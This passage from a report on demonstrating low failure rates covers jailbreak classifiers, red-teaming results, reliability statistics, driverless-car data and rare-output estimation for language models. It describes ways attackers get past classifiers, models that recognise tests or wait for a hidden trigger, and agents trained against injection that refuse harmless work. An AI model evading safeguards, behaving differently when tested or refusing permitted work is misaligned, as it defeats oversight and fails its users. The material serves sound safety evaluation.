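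*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past this kind of design by scattering a request through harmless text or disguising the answer. Anthropic's newer classifiers therefore judge the answer together with the request. In the production version, a check on the model's internal activity, which takes very little compute, screens all exchanges and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. This check and the larger classifier worked better together than two separate language-model classifiers because their mistakes were less similar.

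The table compares four versions. A "serious vulnerability" is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Relative computing cost of the safeguard | Attack attempts | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
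| Request and answer judged together | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The production version uses much less compute, but the evidence that it is more secure is weaker. If it were no more secure than the two classifiers in sequence, 198,000 attempts would reveal an average of 1.7 serious vulnerabilities, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the oldest version's rate, that chance would be about 12%. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

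The one serious vulnerability in the production version took 30 hours to find, compared with 26 minutes for a failure of Redwood's final classifier. The two tasks are too different to compare exactly, but the gap suggests that the best safeguards have become much harder to attack.

### New attacks and false alarms

Adversarial training still works best against the kinds of attack it includes. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) studied attacks that add misleading material to a harmful text. The original classifier passed 69.4% of these texts as safe. After training on the same families of attack, it passed 0.7% to 1.4%. In a fault tree, an assessor could use the lower miss rate only for attacks from these families.

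Some protection carries over to attacks of a similar form. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) trained a model to resist sentences inserted into a text to sway its choice among several options. This reduced the success rate of other inserted sentences by 18 to 30 percentage points, but that of attacks using unusual characters by only one or two. Training against attacks that garbled individual characters made the model more vulnerable to an attack that flooded it with text.

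Testing against a fixed list of attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) tested a detector that had no adversarial training. On one set of tasks for AI agents, none of the fixed attacks succeeded, but 8% of attacks succeeded when the attacker could adapt to the detector.

Redwood had suggested updating the classifier more often, and *DARWIN* (2026) describes a way to automate this. For each training example, an attacking program tries a series of disguises until one fools the classifier, which then trains on that disguised example. The program disguises harmless requests as well as harmful ones, which should make the classifier less likely to treat every disguise as a sign of harm. Redwood suspected that its own classifier had learned this shortcut.

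Training against attacks can also make a model refuse harmless work. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examined agents trained to resist prompt injection. One training method, StruQ, led agents to refuse about 70% of harmless texts containing words common in attacks, including a note on how to "ignore" differences in spacing between files. StruQ also raised the share of tasks left unfinished at the step limit, from 49.5% to 85.6% for Mistral and from 13.3% to 19.6% for Llama 3. A different method left the share for a Llama model almost unchanged, at 14.4%, so the size of the effect depends on the training method and the model.

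Safeguards also differ greatly between companies. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test in which FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, ran 1,500 combinations of publicly documented attacks against each of four leading models. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost for those models is above $14,200 by this method. FAR.AI treats resistance to such attacks as a minimum standard and warns that a model meeting it isn't necessarily secure.

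Specialists can often do more than these standard attacks. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute shares its findings with the companies so they can strengthen their systems, but a repair that blocks only the attack the institute used would leave a model vulnerable to similar ones.

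## Demonstrating a low failure rate by testing

An attacker can prove that a model has a weakness by finding one, but showing that failures are rare enough takes a long record of correct results. The lower the target failure rate, the longer that record has to be.

### The rule of three

A system that fails independently with probability *p* on each use has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of getting through *n* uses without a failure. If that chance is small and the system gets through anyway, its failure rate is probably lower than *p*. Assessors often set the limit at 5%:

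(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*). The top of this fraction is almost exactly −3, and the bottom is very nearly −*p* when *p* is small, so

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

Under the *rule of three*, if *n* independent trials show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*. The confidence level describes the test, not the system. At 95% confidence, a system with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass by luck only one time in 20.

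| Target | Trials without failure, 95% confidence | Trials without failure, 99% confidence | Time needed at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per use | 3,000 | 4,600 | Under three hours of the triage tool's traffic |
| 10⁻⁵ per use | 300,000 | 460,000 | Eleven days of its traffic |
| 10⁻⁷ per use | 30 million | 46 million | Three years of its traffic |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours | 342,000 years on one machine |

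The triage service can therefore test its target of one error in 100,000 uses, although somebody has to check the results. If 2% of patients need urgent care, only about 6,000 of the 300,000 uses test the tool. A service that already had 6,000 representative urgent cases could use those alone. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, in the last row, is far too low to demonstrate by testing, because even 1,000 machines running day and night would take 342 years.

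A system that is better than the target can also fail this test. A tool that errs half as often as the target allows has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 uses without an error, and one that errs a tenth as often has a 74% chance. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs a system that errs far less often than the target allows.

### What one failure does to the count

If the test allows one failure, the assessor has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

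(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The solution is about 4.74/*p*, so the test becomes 58% longer. Each further failure adds about 1.5/*p*.

| Failures seen | Trials needed at 95% confidence | For a target of 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*p* | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/*p* | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.30/*p* | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.75/*p* | 775,000 |

If a service planned for 300,000 uses, saw one error and extended the test to 474,000, it would give the tool a second chance to pass. A tool exactly at the limit would then pass at either stage 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and more extensions would raise that figure further. The service should therefore decide before it starts how many failures it will allow and when it will stop. It also has to avoid changing the tool during the test, because a repair produces a different tool.

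### Testing times for life-critical software

In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered aircraft control software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. Observing one failure would take, on average, 1.14 million years with one copy, 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli add that these systems cost so much that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

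Testing goes faster if the system makes few decisions and a computer can replay them quickly. Suppose testing one decision takes a tenth of a second. The expected testing time is then 1.14 million years for a system that makes ten decisions a second, 32 years for one that makes a decision every hour, and 16 days for one that makes a decision every month. Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually need longer for each decision, and that checking an answer can take longer than producing it. For AI, checking is often the larger problem. A triage model might process 300,000 stored cases in an afternoon, but doctors who spent five minutes on each would need 25,000 hours to check the answers.

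Engineers have tried to shorten the test with *reliability growth models*. These use a program's past failures and repairs to predict how reliable it is after the latest repair, so that nobody has to test the final version from the beginning. Butler and Finelli applied one to six experimental programs. In the first program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as the programmers removed bugs. At ten inputs a second, the flight requirement is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the program would meet it after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. For a slow system that receives one input a minute, it would still take between 19 and 66 years, even with testing 1,000 times faster than real time.

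This is because tests first find the faults that cause errors most often. Each remaining fault is harder to find, and removing it improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

### Why testers cannot show that safeguards fail independently

Redundancy could avoid the need for a long test if the redundant programs fail independently. Suppose three separately written programs vote, each fails once in a million runs, and they run once a second. With independent failures, the chance that two fail together is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. An engineer could then test each program in a feasible time and calculate a combined failure rate too low to measure directly. Without independence, the three programs could fail together at any rate from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

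Knight and Leveson had already found that separately written programs share failures much more often than chance would predict. Butler and Finelli's objection would apply even if experiments had found no shared failures. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a joint rate more than 300 times too low. To rule this out, testers would have to measure the joint failure rate itself, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Experiments can therefore disprove independence in fairly unreliable programs, but they can't confirm it at the low failure rates needed when failures are catastrophic.

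The triage service faces the same obstacle if it tests its model and its checking program separately. To show that the model errs at most once in 1,000 uses, it needs 3,000 uses. To show that the check misses at most one in 100 of the model's errors, it needs only 300 errors, all of them caught. But a model that errs once in 1,000 uses needs about 300,000 uses to make 300 errors, so testing the two separately doesn't reduce the number of uses needed. Invented errors would be quicker to collect, but they might not reveal a blind spot that the two programs share.

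### What a failure-free period predicts

Instead of asking how low the failure rate is, an operator may want to know how long a system that has never failed will continue without failing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answered this with Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a *prior belief* about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. They started by treating every failure rate as equally likely, as in the earlier estimate for a model that behaves well throughout training. A system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing then has this chance of running for a further time *t*:

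*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

After eleven days without an error, the triage service has an even chance of running another eleven days without one, and about a 3% chance of running a whole year. An operator must observe a billion failure-free hours before a system has an even chance of running a billion more without failure.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that it is unrealistic to assume engineers start from complete ignorance. They therefore asked what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 hours of testing, that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, the person must already have given it a 46% chance, so nearly all the confidence has to come from something other than the test.

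Littlewood and Strigini examined where else it might come from, and found that each source has limits:

- **A developer's record.** If a method has produced *n* successful systems out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next system misses its target.
- **Safety margins.** An engineer can load a bridge with twice its expected traffic and infer that it will hold under less. Software fails on particular combinations of inputs, not under some measurable stress, so a hard test doesn't guarantee success on an easy one.
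- **Mathematical proof.** A proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

An assessor who combines several kinds of evidence can make a stronger claim, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect the gain to be dramatic.

In the newsletter article *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged that the basic message of their earlier work still held. Much cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt had shifted to the simulator and the *test oracle*, the person or program that decides whether each result is correct. They regretted that nobody had kept records of how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a universal limit on the reliability an assessor can demonstrate,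 such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing.

### Combining tests with prior confidence

Experts can rarely describe a complete prior belief, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues ask an expert for only one statement, such as "I am 99% confident that the failure rate is below one in 2,000". They then assume the most pessimistic prior belief consistent with that statement.

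Before any testing, the most pessimistic belief is a 99% chance that the rate is exactly one in 2,000 and a 1% chance that the system always fails. If *y* is the claimed rate and *x* is the expert's doubt, the chance of failure on the next demand is

*x* + *y* − *xy*

This comes to 0.0105, or about one in 95, which is 21 times the figure the expert claimed. Almost all of the 0.0105 comes from the 1% of doubt.

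A short test helps a great deal, because it rules out a system that always fails. After *n* demands without failure, the worst remaining possibility is a failure rate of roughly 1/*n*, which is high enough to matter but low enough for the test to have missed it. After 50 successful demands, the chance of failure on the next one falls to 0.000573, or about one in 1,750, which is only slightly worse than the expert's original claim.

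Now suppose the triage service's experts have some confidence that their tool errs less than once in 200,000 uses, twice as good as the target. Under the same method, the number of correct uses they need before they can treat the rate as one in 100,000 depends heavily on that confidence:

| Prior confidence in a rate below 1 in 200,000 | Correct uses needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | About 740 |
| 90% | About 7,900 |
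| 50% | About 56,000 |

All three figures are well below 300,000, but they are based on a slightly different criterion. They limit the experts' overall probability that the next use will fail, whereas the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence. The smaller figures also depend on the prior belief, and a short test would be unlikely to reveal that the belief was wrong. A tool that erred once in 10,000 uses, ten times the target rate, would still have a 93% chance of passing a test of 740 uses.

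However long the test, this method never supports a claim better than the expert's original figure unless the expert also gives the system some chance of having no faults. That assumption may be reasonable for a few lines of code that cap a drug dose, but hardly for a large learned model. Bishop and colleagues also warn that a belief that is pessimistic about the next demand may not be pessimistic about surviving a million demands, so an operator who wants the chance of surviving a million has to calculate it separately.

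### Driverless cars

Road deaths are rare enough per mile to make testing difficult, though a large fleet can eventually gather useful evidence. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. For every 100 million miles driven, Americans had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes. The last column of the table gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that driverless cars are safer than human drivers, assuming they really are 20% safer.

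| Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure to show a rate no worse | Miles to show an improvement if the cars are 20% safer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover 275 million miles in 12.5 years and 11 billion miles in about 500 years. The distance needed grows quickly as the cars' safety gets closer to that of human drivers. Showing that the cars had a death rate only 5% lower than human drivers would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before releasing the cars, and that some uncertainty would remain even with other methods.

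Ten years later, one company has nearly reached the first of these distances, though mostly by carrying passengers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million through March, so the fleet now covers about 50 million miles in three months. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same five areas, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most:

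| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 1,020 crashes that injured someone, and Waymo's cars had about 180, a difference too large to put down to chance. The reported figures imply that Waymo's cars had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with the 58 expected of human drivers. Three is a small number, but even the upper end of its 95% range, about nine, would be a reduction of 85%.

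The data can't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, because this last category combines deaths with serious injuries, which are much more common. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of their 95% standard, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The national rate also covers motorways and country roads, so it is only a rough guide to city streets. But the prospects are better than the figure of 11 billion miles suggests, because it assumes only a modest improvement. If the cars cut deaths by 95%, as they seem to have cut the combined category, they would have an 86% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

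Driving more miles doesn't reduce some doubts about the comparison. Waymo calculates the results itself, though it uses crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator and publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. It adjusts the human figures for unreported injuries but not for the time of day, and its current cities have little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) observe that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo also says that it can't easily compare its cars with unimpaired drivers alone, because nobody records how many miles those drivers travel.

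The evidence also came after the cars were on the road. Before each software release, Waymo uses a separate process to decide whether the software is safe enough, and it later uses the crash data to check that process.

Kalra and Paddock deliberately considered only miles driven. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on an engineering mailing list, a researcher whose group reworked the problem to include prior beliefs calls this unrealistic. Anyone developing a car, the researcher argues, would take precautions that justify some confidence in it before it drives. The researcher adds that strong claims remain hard to prove even with that prior confidence.

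### What breaks the inference for AI

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) warn in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that developers usually can't get a valid failure rate just by counting successes and applying the rule of three. The rule requires the same mix of inputs in testing and in use, independent trials, a constant chance of failure and perfect detection of failures. An AI model can violate all four conditions, often in ways that are harder to notice than in the conventional software they were writing about.

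**Unrepresentative tests.** Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs in testing must be identical to the mix in the new use, not just similar. For example, a particular input can switch some industrial software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. If the test records never contain that input but the new user's equipment occasionally produces it, a perfect record is no evidence of how the software will behave on those occasions. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software didn't depend on satellite positioning, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

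A system can miss a demanding target because of errors on a small group of cases that the tests left out. Suppose 1% of the triage tool's patients describe their symptoms in a language that the tests didn't include, and the tool errs on one in 100 of them. Even if it never errs on anyone else, its error rate is one in 10,000 uses, ten times the target.

**Dependent trials.** If each patient in the test describes the same symptoms twice and the tool gives the same answer both times, 300,000 uses contain only 150,000 independent trials, and a test with no failures shows a failure rate below one in 50,000. An AI agent's steps may also be dependent if it keeps notes, since it may fail at step 90 because of something it recorded at step 10. Ladkin and Littlewood solve this problem for conventional software by treating everything between one reset and the next as a single trial. For an agent that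 takes 100 actions per session, 300,000 correct actions then count as 3,000 correct sessions, which show only that fewer than one session in 1,000 fails.

**Updates.** A repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the new version for a long time without seeing it fail. Retraining a model can change its answers to questions unrelated to the repair, so the case for restarting the test is at least as strong. Frequent updates therefore limit the reliability that ordinary use can demonstrate. If the triage service replaces its model every month, each version handles about 830,000 uses, and even a perfect record shows only that it errs less than once in about 280,000 uses. The service could also test new versions on stored cases, but only if those cases still resembled its current patients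 and had not been used in training.

Driverless cars have the same difficulty, since Waymo's 271 million miles come from a succession of software releases. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions later work on how much confidence should carry over when the car or its use changes. Some confidence should carry over if the change is small and its effects are well understood, but the developer has to argue for it.

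**Graders that miss failures.** Because experts can't mark hundreds of thousands of answers, developers often use another AI model as the grader. If the grader detects a share *c* of the failures and reports none in *n* trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(*cn*), not 3/*n*. With a grader that detects 60% of errors, the triage test needs 500,000 uses instead of 300,000. This correction works only if the grader is equally likely to detect every kind of error. Models often share blind spots, even when different companies built them, and no number of extra trials will reveal an error that both the model and its grader miss. False alarms also add work, because a person has to check each one to rule out a real error. A grader that wrongly rejects one correct answer in 1,000 will raise about 300 false alarms in 300,000 uses.

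**Models that recognise a test.** Conventional software can behave differently under test by accident, as with the maintenance mode. A capable model may also pick up signs that it is being tested, such as invented names, unusually tidy descriptions or a patient who never replies. Even if it isn't deceptive, it may have learned to answer more carefully when a question looks like part of a test. A deceptive model, like Christiano's example that waits for a particular number, would behave well because it is being tested.

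In either case, the results describe the model's behaviour in tests it recognises. If it recognises half of them, only the other half count towards the 300,000. If it recognises all of them, a perfect record is no evidence about real use, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't help. The assessor usually doesn't know what proportion of the tests the model recognises.

The triage service could make it harder for the tool to recognize that it is being tested by running it silently on real patients while nurses continue to make the decisions. The tool would receive the same inputs as in later use, which would also make the test representative. This wouldn't expose a model that fails only on a certain date or after a rare signal, since neither might occur during the trial. An agent that acts in the world is harder to test this way, because it may detect that its actions have no effect.

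### Whether an undemonstrable target is worth setting

A target of one failure in a billion hours may seem meaningless if nobody can show that a system meets it. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that some practitioners they respect consider such numbers a waste of resources and an invitation to self-delusion. In 1993, the two had made a related criticism of how authorities certified aviation software. They said the authorities wanted a very low probability of failure, accepted that nobody could prove it, and then certified the software on other grounds that did not provide the assurance needed. Butler and Finelli thought the only options were to relax the requirement until someone could test it or to give up on measuring it by experiment, and they found neither appealing.

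The target failure rate depends on how much harm people are willing to accept, however difficult it is to test. Littlewood and Strigini consider aviation's limit reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems, each of which adds risk. Dropping this limit because no test can confirm that a system meets it would leave passengers facing the same risk with less information about it.

A strict target can also improve a design by showing which components are relied on too heavily. At Sizewell B, the limit for the software-based protection system was originally one failure in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure. Reviewers then went back to the safety argument for the whole plant and found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because the simpler hardware system could support a stronger claim.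 The regulators licensed the reactor on that basis, and extensive tests later confirmed the 1-in-1,000 figure with high confidence. At 99% confidence, this takes only about 4,600 demands without a failure. Without a numerical target, nobody would have known that the original claim was unsupported or how much the hardware system had to contribute.

This defence works only if someone acts on the gap between the target and the evidence. A company that announces a target of 10⁻⁹ and treats good development practice as proof that it has met the target gains only false assurance. Littlewood and Strigini's alternatives are to keep the system out of service, use it while admitting limited confidence, or openly set a less strict requirement as a political decision about acceptable risk.

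Redesign can sometimes avoid that choice. For a 99% chance of no deaths in a year, the triage service must meet its stricter target of one error in 10 million uses, which takes three years of perfect results to demonstrate. If follow-up calls from nurses made each error ten times less likely to cause a death, the target would become one in a million. The service could test that in less than four months, though it would also have to show that the calls reduced the risk by that much.

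## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

The triage service needs 300,000 uses without an error to demonstrate its target of one error in 100,000, and a target 100 times stricter would need 30 million. A tester can sometimes estimate the failure rate much sooner by concentrating on cases where failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for that selection. This can work even when a random sample of the same size would almost certainly contain no failures.

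### Importance sampling

In an ordinary random test, the inputs *x* come from the mix that the system will meet in use, *p*. In *importance sampling*, the tester draws them from another mix, *q*, in which failures are more common, and counts each failure with a weight of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). After *n* draws,

failure rate ≈ (1/*n*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all the failures

Suppose one triage patient in 1,000 takes blood thinners and has just hit their head, and the tool errs on 1% of these patients and on nobody else. Its error rate is one in 100,000, so a random sample of 1,000 patients has only about a 1% chance of containing an error. If the tester instead takes 500 patients from this group and 500 others, they can expect five errors. The group is 500 times as common in the test as in real use, so each error is counted as 1/500, or 0.002, of an error. The estimated error rate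 is then 5 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000, or one in 100,000. Random sampling would need about 500,000 patients to produce five errors.

The estimate is *unbiased*, which means that it would be right on average if the tester repeated the test many times. But if the tool makes rare errors that nobody suspected, a single test will probably give a figure that is far too low. Suppose the tool also errs on one in 10,000 of the other patients, so its true error rate is 11 times higher. There is a 95% chance that the 500 other patients in the test include no such error, and the tester will then still report one in 100,000. In most of the remaining cases, one error turns up with a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to 18 times the true rate.

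The ideal *q* would contain only failures, each appearing as often as it does among real failures. Anyone who could construct this *q* would already know the failure rate, so in practice testers have to guess at *q*.

### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* replaces the guess with a score, *s*, that shows how close the system came to failing, where 0 or more means failure. For a car, it could be based on the distance to the nearest pedestrian. The tester sets a series of levels, *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on up to 0, and multiplies the chances of getting from each level to the next:

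P(*s* ≥ 0) = P(*s* ≥ *L*₁) × P(*s* ≥ *L*₂ | *s* ≥ *L*₁) × … × P(*s* ≥ 0 | *s* ≥ *L*ₖ₋₁)

If each step has a one in ten chance, six steps together have a one in a million chance, and the tester can measure each step with a modest sample.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, apply this method to neural networks. They draw 10,000 random inputs, keep the 10% with the highest scores, and copy these until they have 10,000 again. The lowest score kept becomes the new level. They then make many small random changes to each copy, rejecting any that would take its score below that level, and repeat the selection. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) lists choosing the levels as one of the method's practical difficulties. Keeping a fixed share of the inputs each time sets the levels automatically.

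One of their tests used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, together with 500 statements about its behaviour. Other researchers had already proved that 172 of the statements are each violated by at least one input and that no input violates the other 328. Splitting classified all 500 correctly, taking about three seconds per statement. Random sampling with ten billion inputs took about three minutes per statement and missed eight of the 172. The two methods' estimates agreed closely for violations more common than about one in three million, which random sampling could measure accurately.

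Splitting works only if the score rises as inputs get closer to a failure. If a model misbehaves only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, as in Christiano's example, every other input may look equally safe, and the score then can't guide the search. Webb and colleagues also stop the search and return an estimate of zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen floor. They warn that the method may be unsuitable where an attacker is looking for inputs that cause such rare failures.

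### Using the failures of weaker agents

A crash either happens or doesn't, so there may be no useful score for how close a test came to one. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, instead relied on agents failing more often early in training. They trained a second network on those early failures to predict which starting conditions were dangerous. They then tested the finished agent mostly on those conditions and used importance sampling to correct the estimated failure rate for that selection.

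They tried this on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated human body, which failed if it fell over. After training, the body fell about once in 110,000 attempts. Random testing would need over 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more attempts than the agent made in all of its training. The table gives the number of attempts needed with each method. The first two rows are medians across five agents.

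| Task | Random testing | Guided testing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one crash | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one fall | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the crash rate to within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the fall rate to within a factor of three | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

Targeted testing saves fewer tests when estimating a failure rate than when finding a single failure, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to account for every kind of failure in proportion to how often it occurs.

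The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. If an old version of the triage tool mostly missed strokes and the new one mostly misses blood poisoning, the predictor will direct testers to the wrong patients. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient then, and that with few samples it will often underestimate the failure rate if the predictor underrates some dangerous conditions. As partial protection, they suggest adding an equal number of random tests, which at most doubles the number of tests needed.

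The researchers also tried repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This often took much less effort than random testing, but one simulated body passed every repeat and still fell in other conditions. A developer who retests a model only on its known failures could likewise wrongly conclude that it no longer fails.

### Searching for inputs or extrapolating from a model's internals

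In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, a project that Christiano advised, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two approaches on models with only one, two or four layers. The inputs were random strings of *tokens* (words or parts of words) from eight sources, such as English text and Python code. For each source, they chose 256 tokens that a model would output next on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They measured the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

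Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the model produce the chosen token. The other two used *activation extrapolation*, which uses the numbers inside the model just before it produces an output to estimate how often it would produce the token, even if it never did so in any run. The better version splits each recorded set of numbers into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, as though the parts were independent. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion combinations.

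Both search methods were more accurate than both extrapolation methods, and the simpler extrapolation method was barely more accurate than using the same best guess for every token. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because a search can fail completely. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a function that turns its input into one of 2²⁵⁶ possible codes. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, so a search would lead to an estimate of zero for that code's probability. Treating the output as random gives the right answer, about one in 2²⁵⁶. Wu and Hilton hope that similar reasoning could one day detect a model that behaves well in training but would behave badly when its input shows that it has been deployed.

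An earlier comparison of these methods adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would know those rates in real use (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026). When they repeated the comparison without the adjustment, the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The better extrapolation method overestimated the rates, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which applies multilevel splitting to the numbers inside the model, was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. The method can also arrive at internal numbers that no real text would produce.

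Their method usually did better when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the extrapolation method did better when they penalised underestimates much more. An assessor worried about catastrophes might therefore prefer the extrapolation method, which tends to overestimate. But that tendency appeared in models with at most four layers, and nobody has shown that it holds in large ones. The rates treated as true in the comparison are also imprecise at the low end, since a rate of one in a billion is based on about four occurrences.

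### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A language model that refuses a dangerous request may still answer it once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this chance for each request in a small test and use the highest values to forecast the highest value among many more requests. They rely on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. It allows three patterns for such values, and they assume one of them, in which the highest chance *p* among *n* requests follows

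−log *p* ∝ *n*⁻ᵇ

for some constant *b*. For example, suppose the highest chance is 10⁻⁸ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻², or 1%, among 10,000 requests and about 10% among 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 requests once each would probably have seen nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest chance that any single request among 10,000 to 90,000 would get the model to give the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. However, the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% of those from a simpler statistical model.

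The forecasts assume that real requests come from the same mix as the test, which isn't true if attackers change their approach after each refusal. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but going from a thousand requests to a billion would be a million-fold extrapolation. Most of their experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because counting every harmful answer would have required far more sampling.

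### Estimating the chance of any harmful answer

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to estimate how often a model gives any harmful answer with less computation. They adjust the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, then sample answers from this unsafe version. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

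Testing a model only once on each request can miss many failures. Researchers put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Importance sampling produced similar estimates to the 10,000 attempts using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a chance of about one in 10,000.

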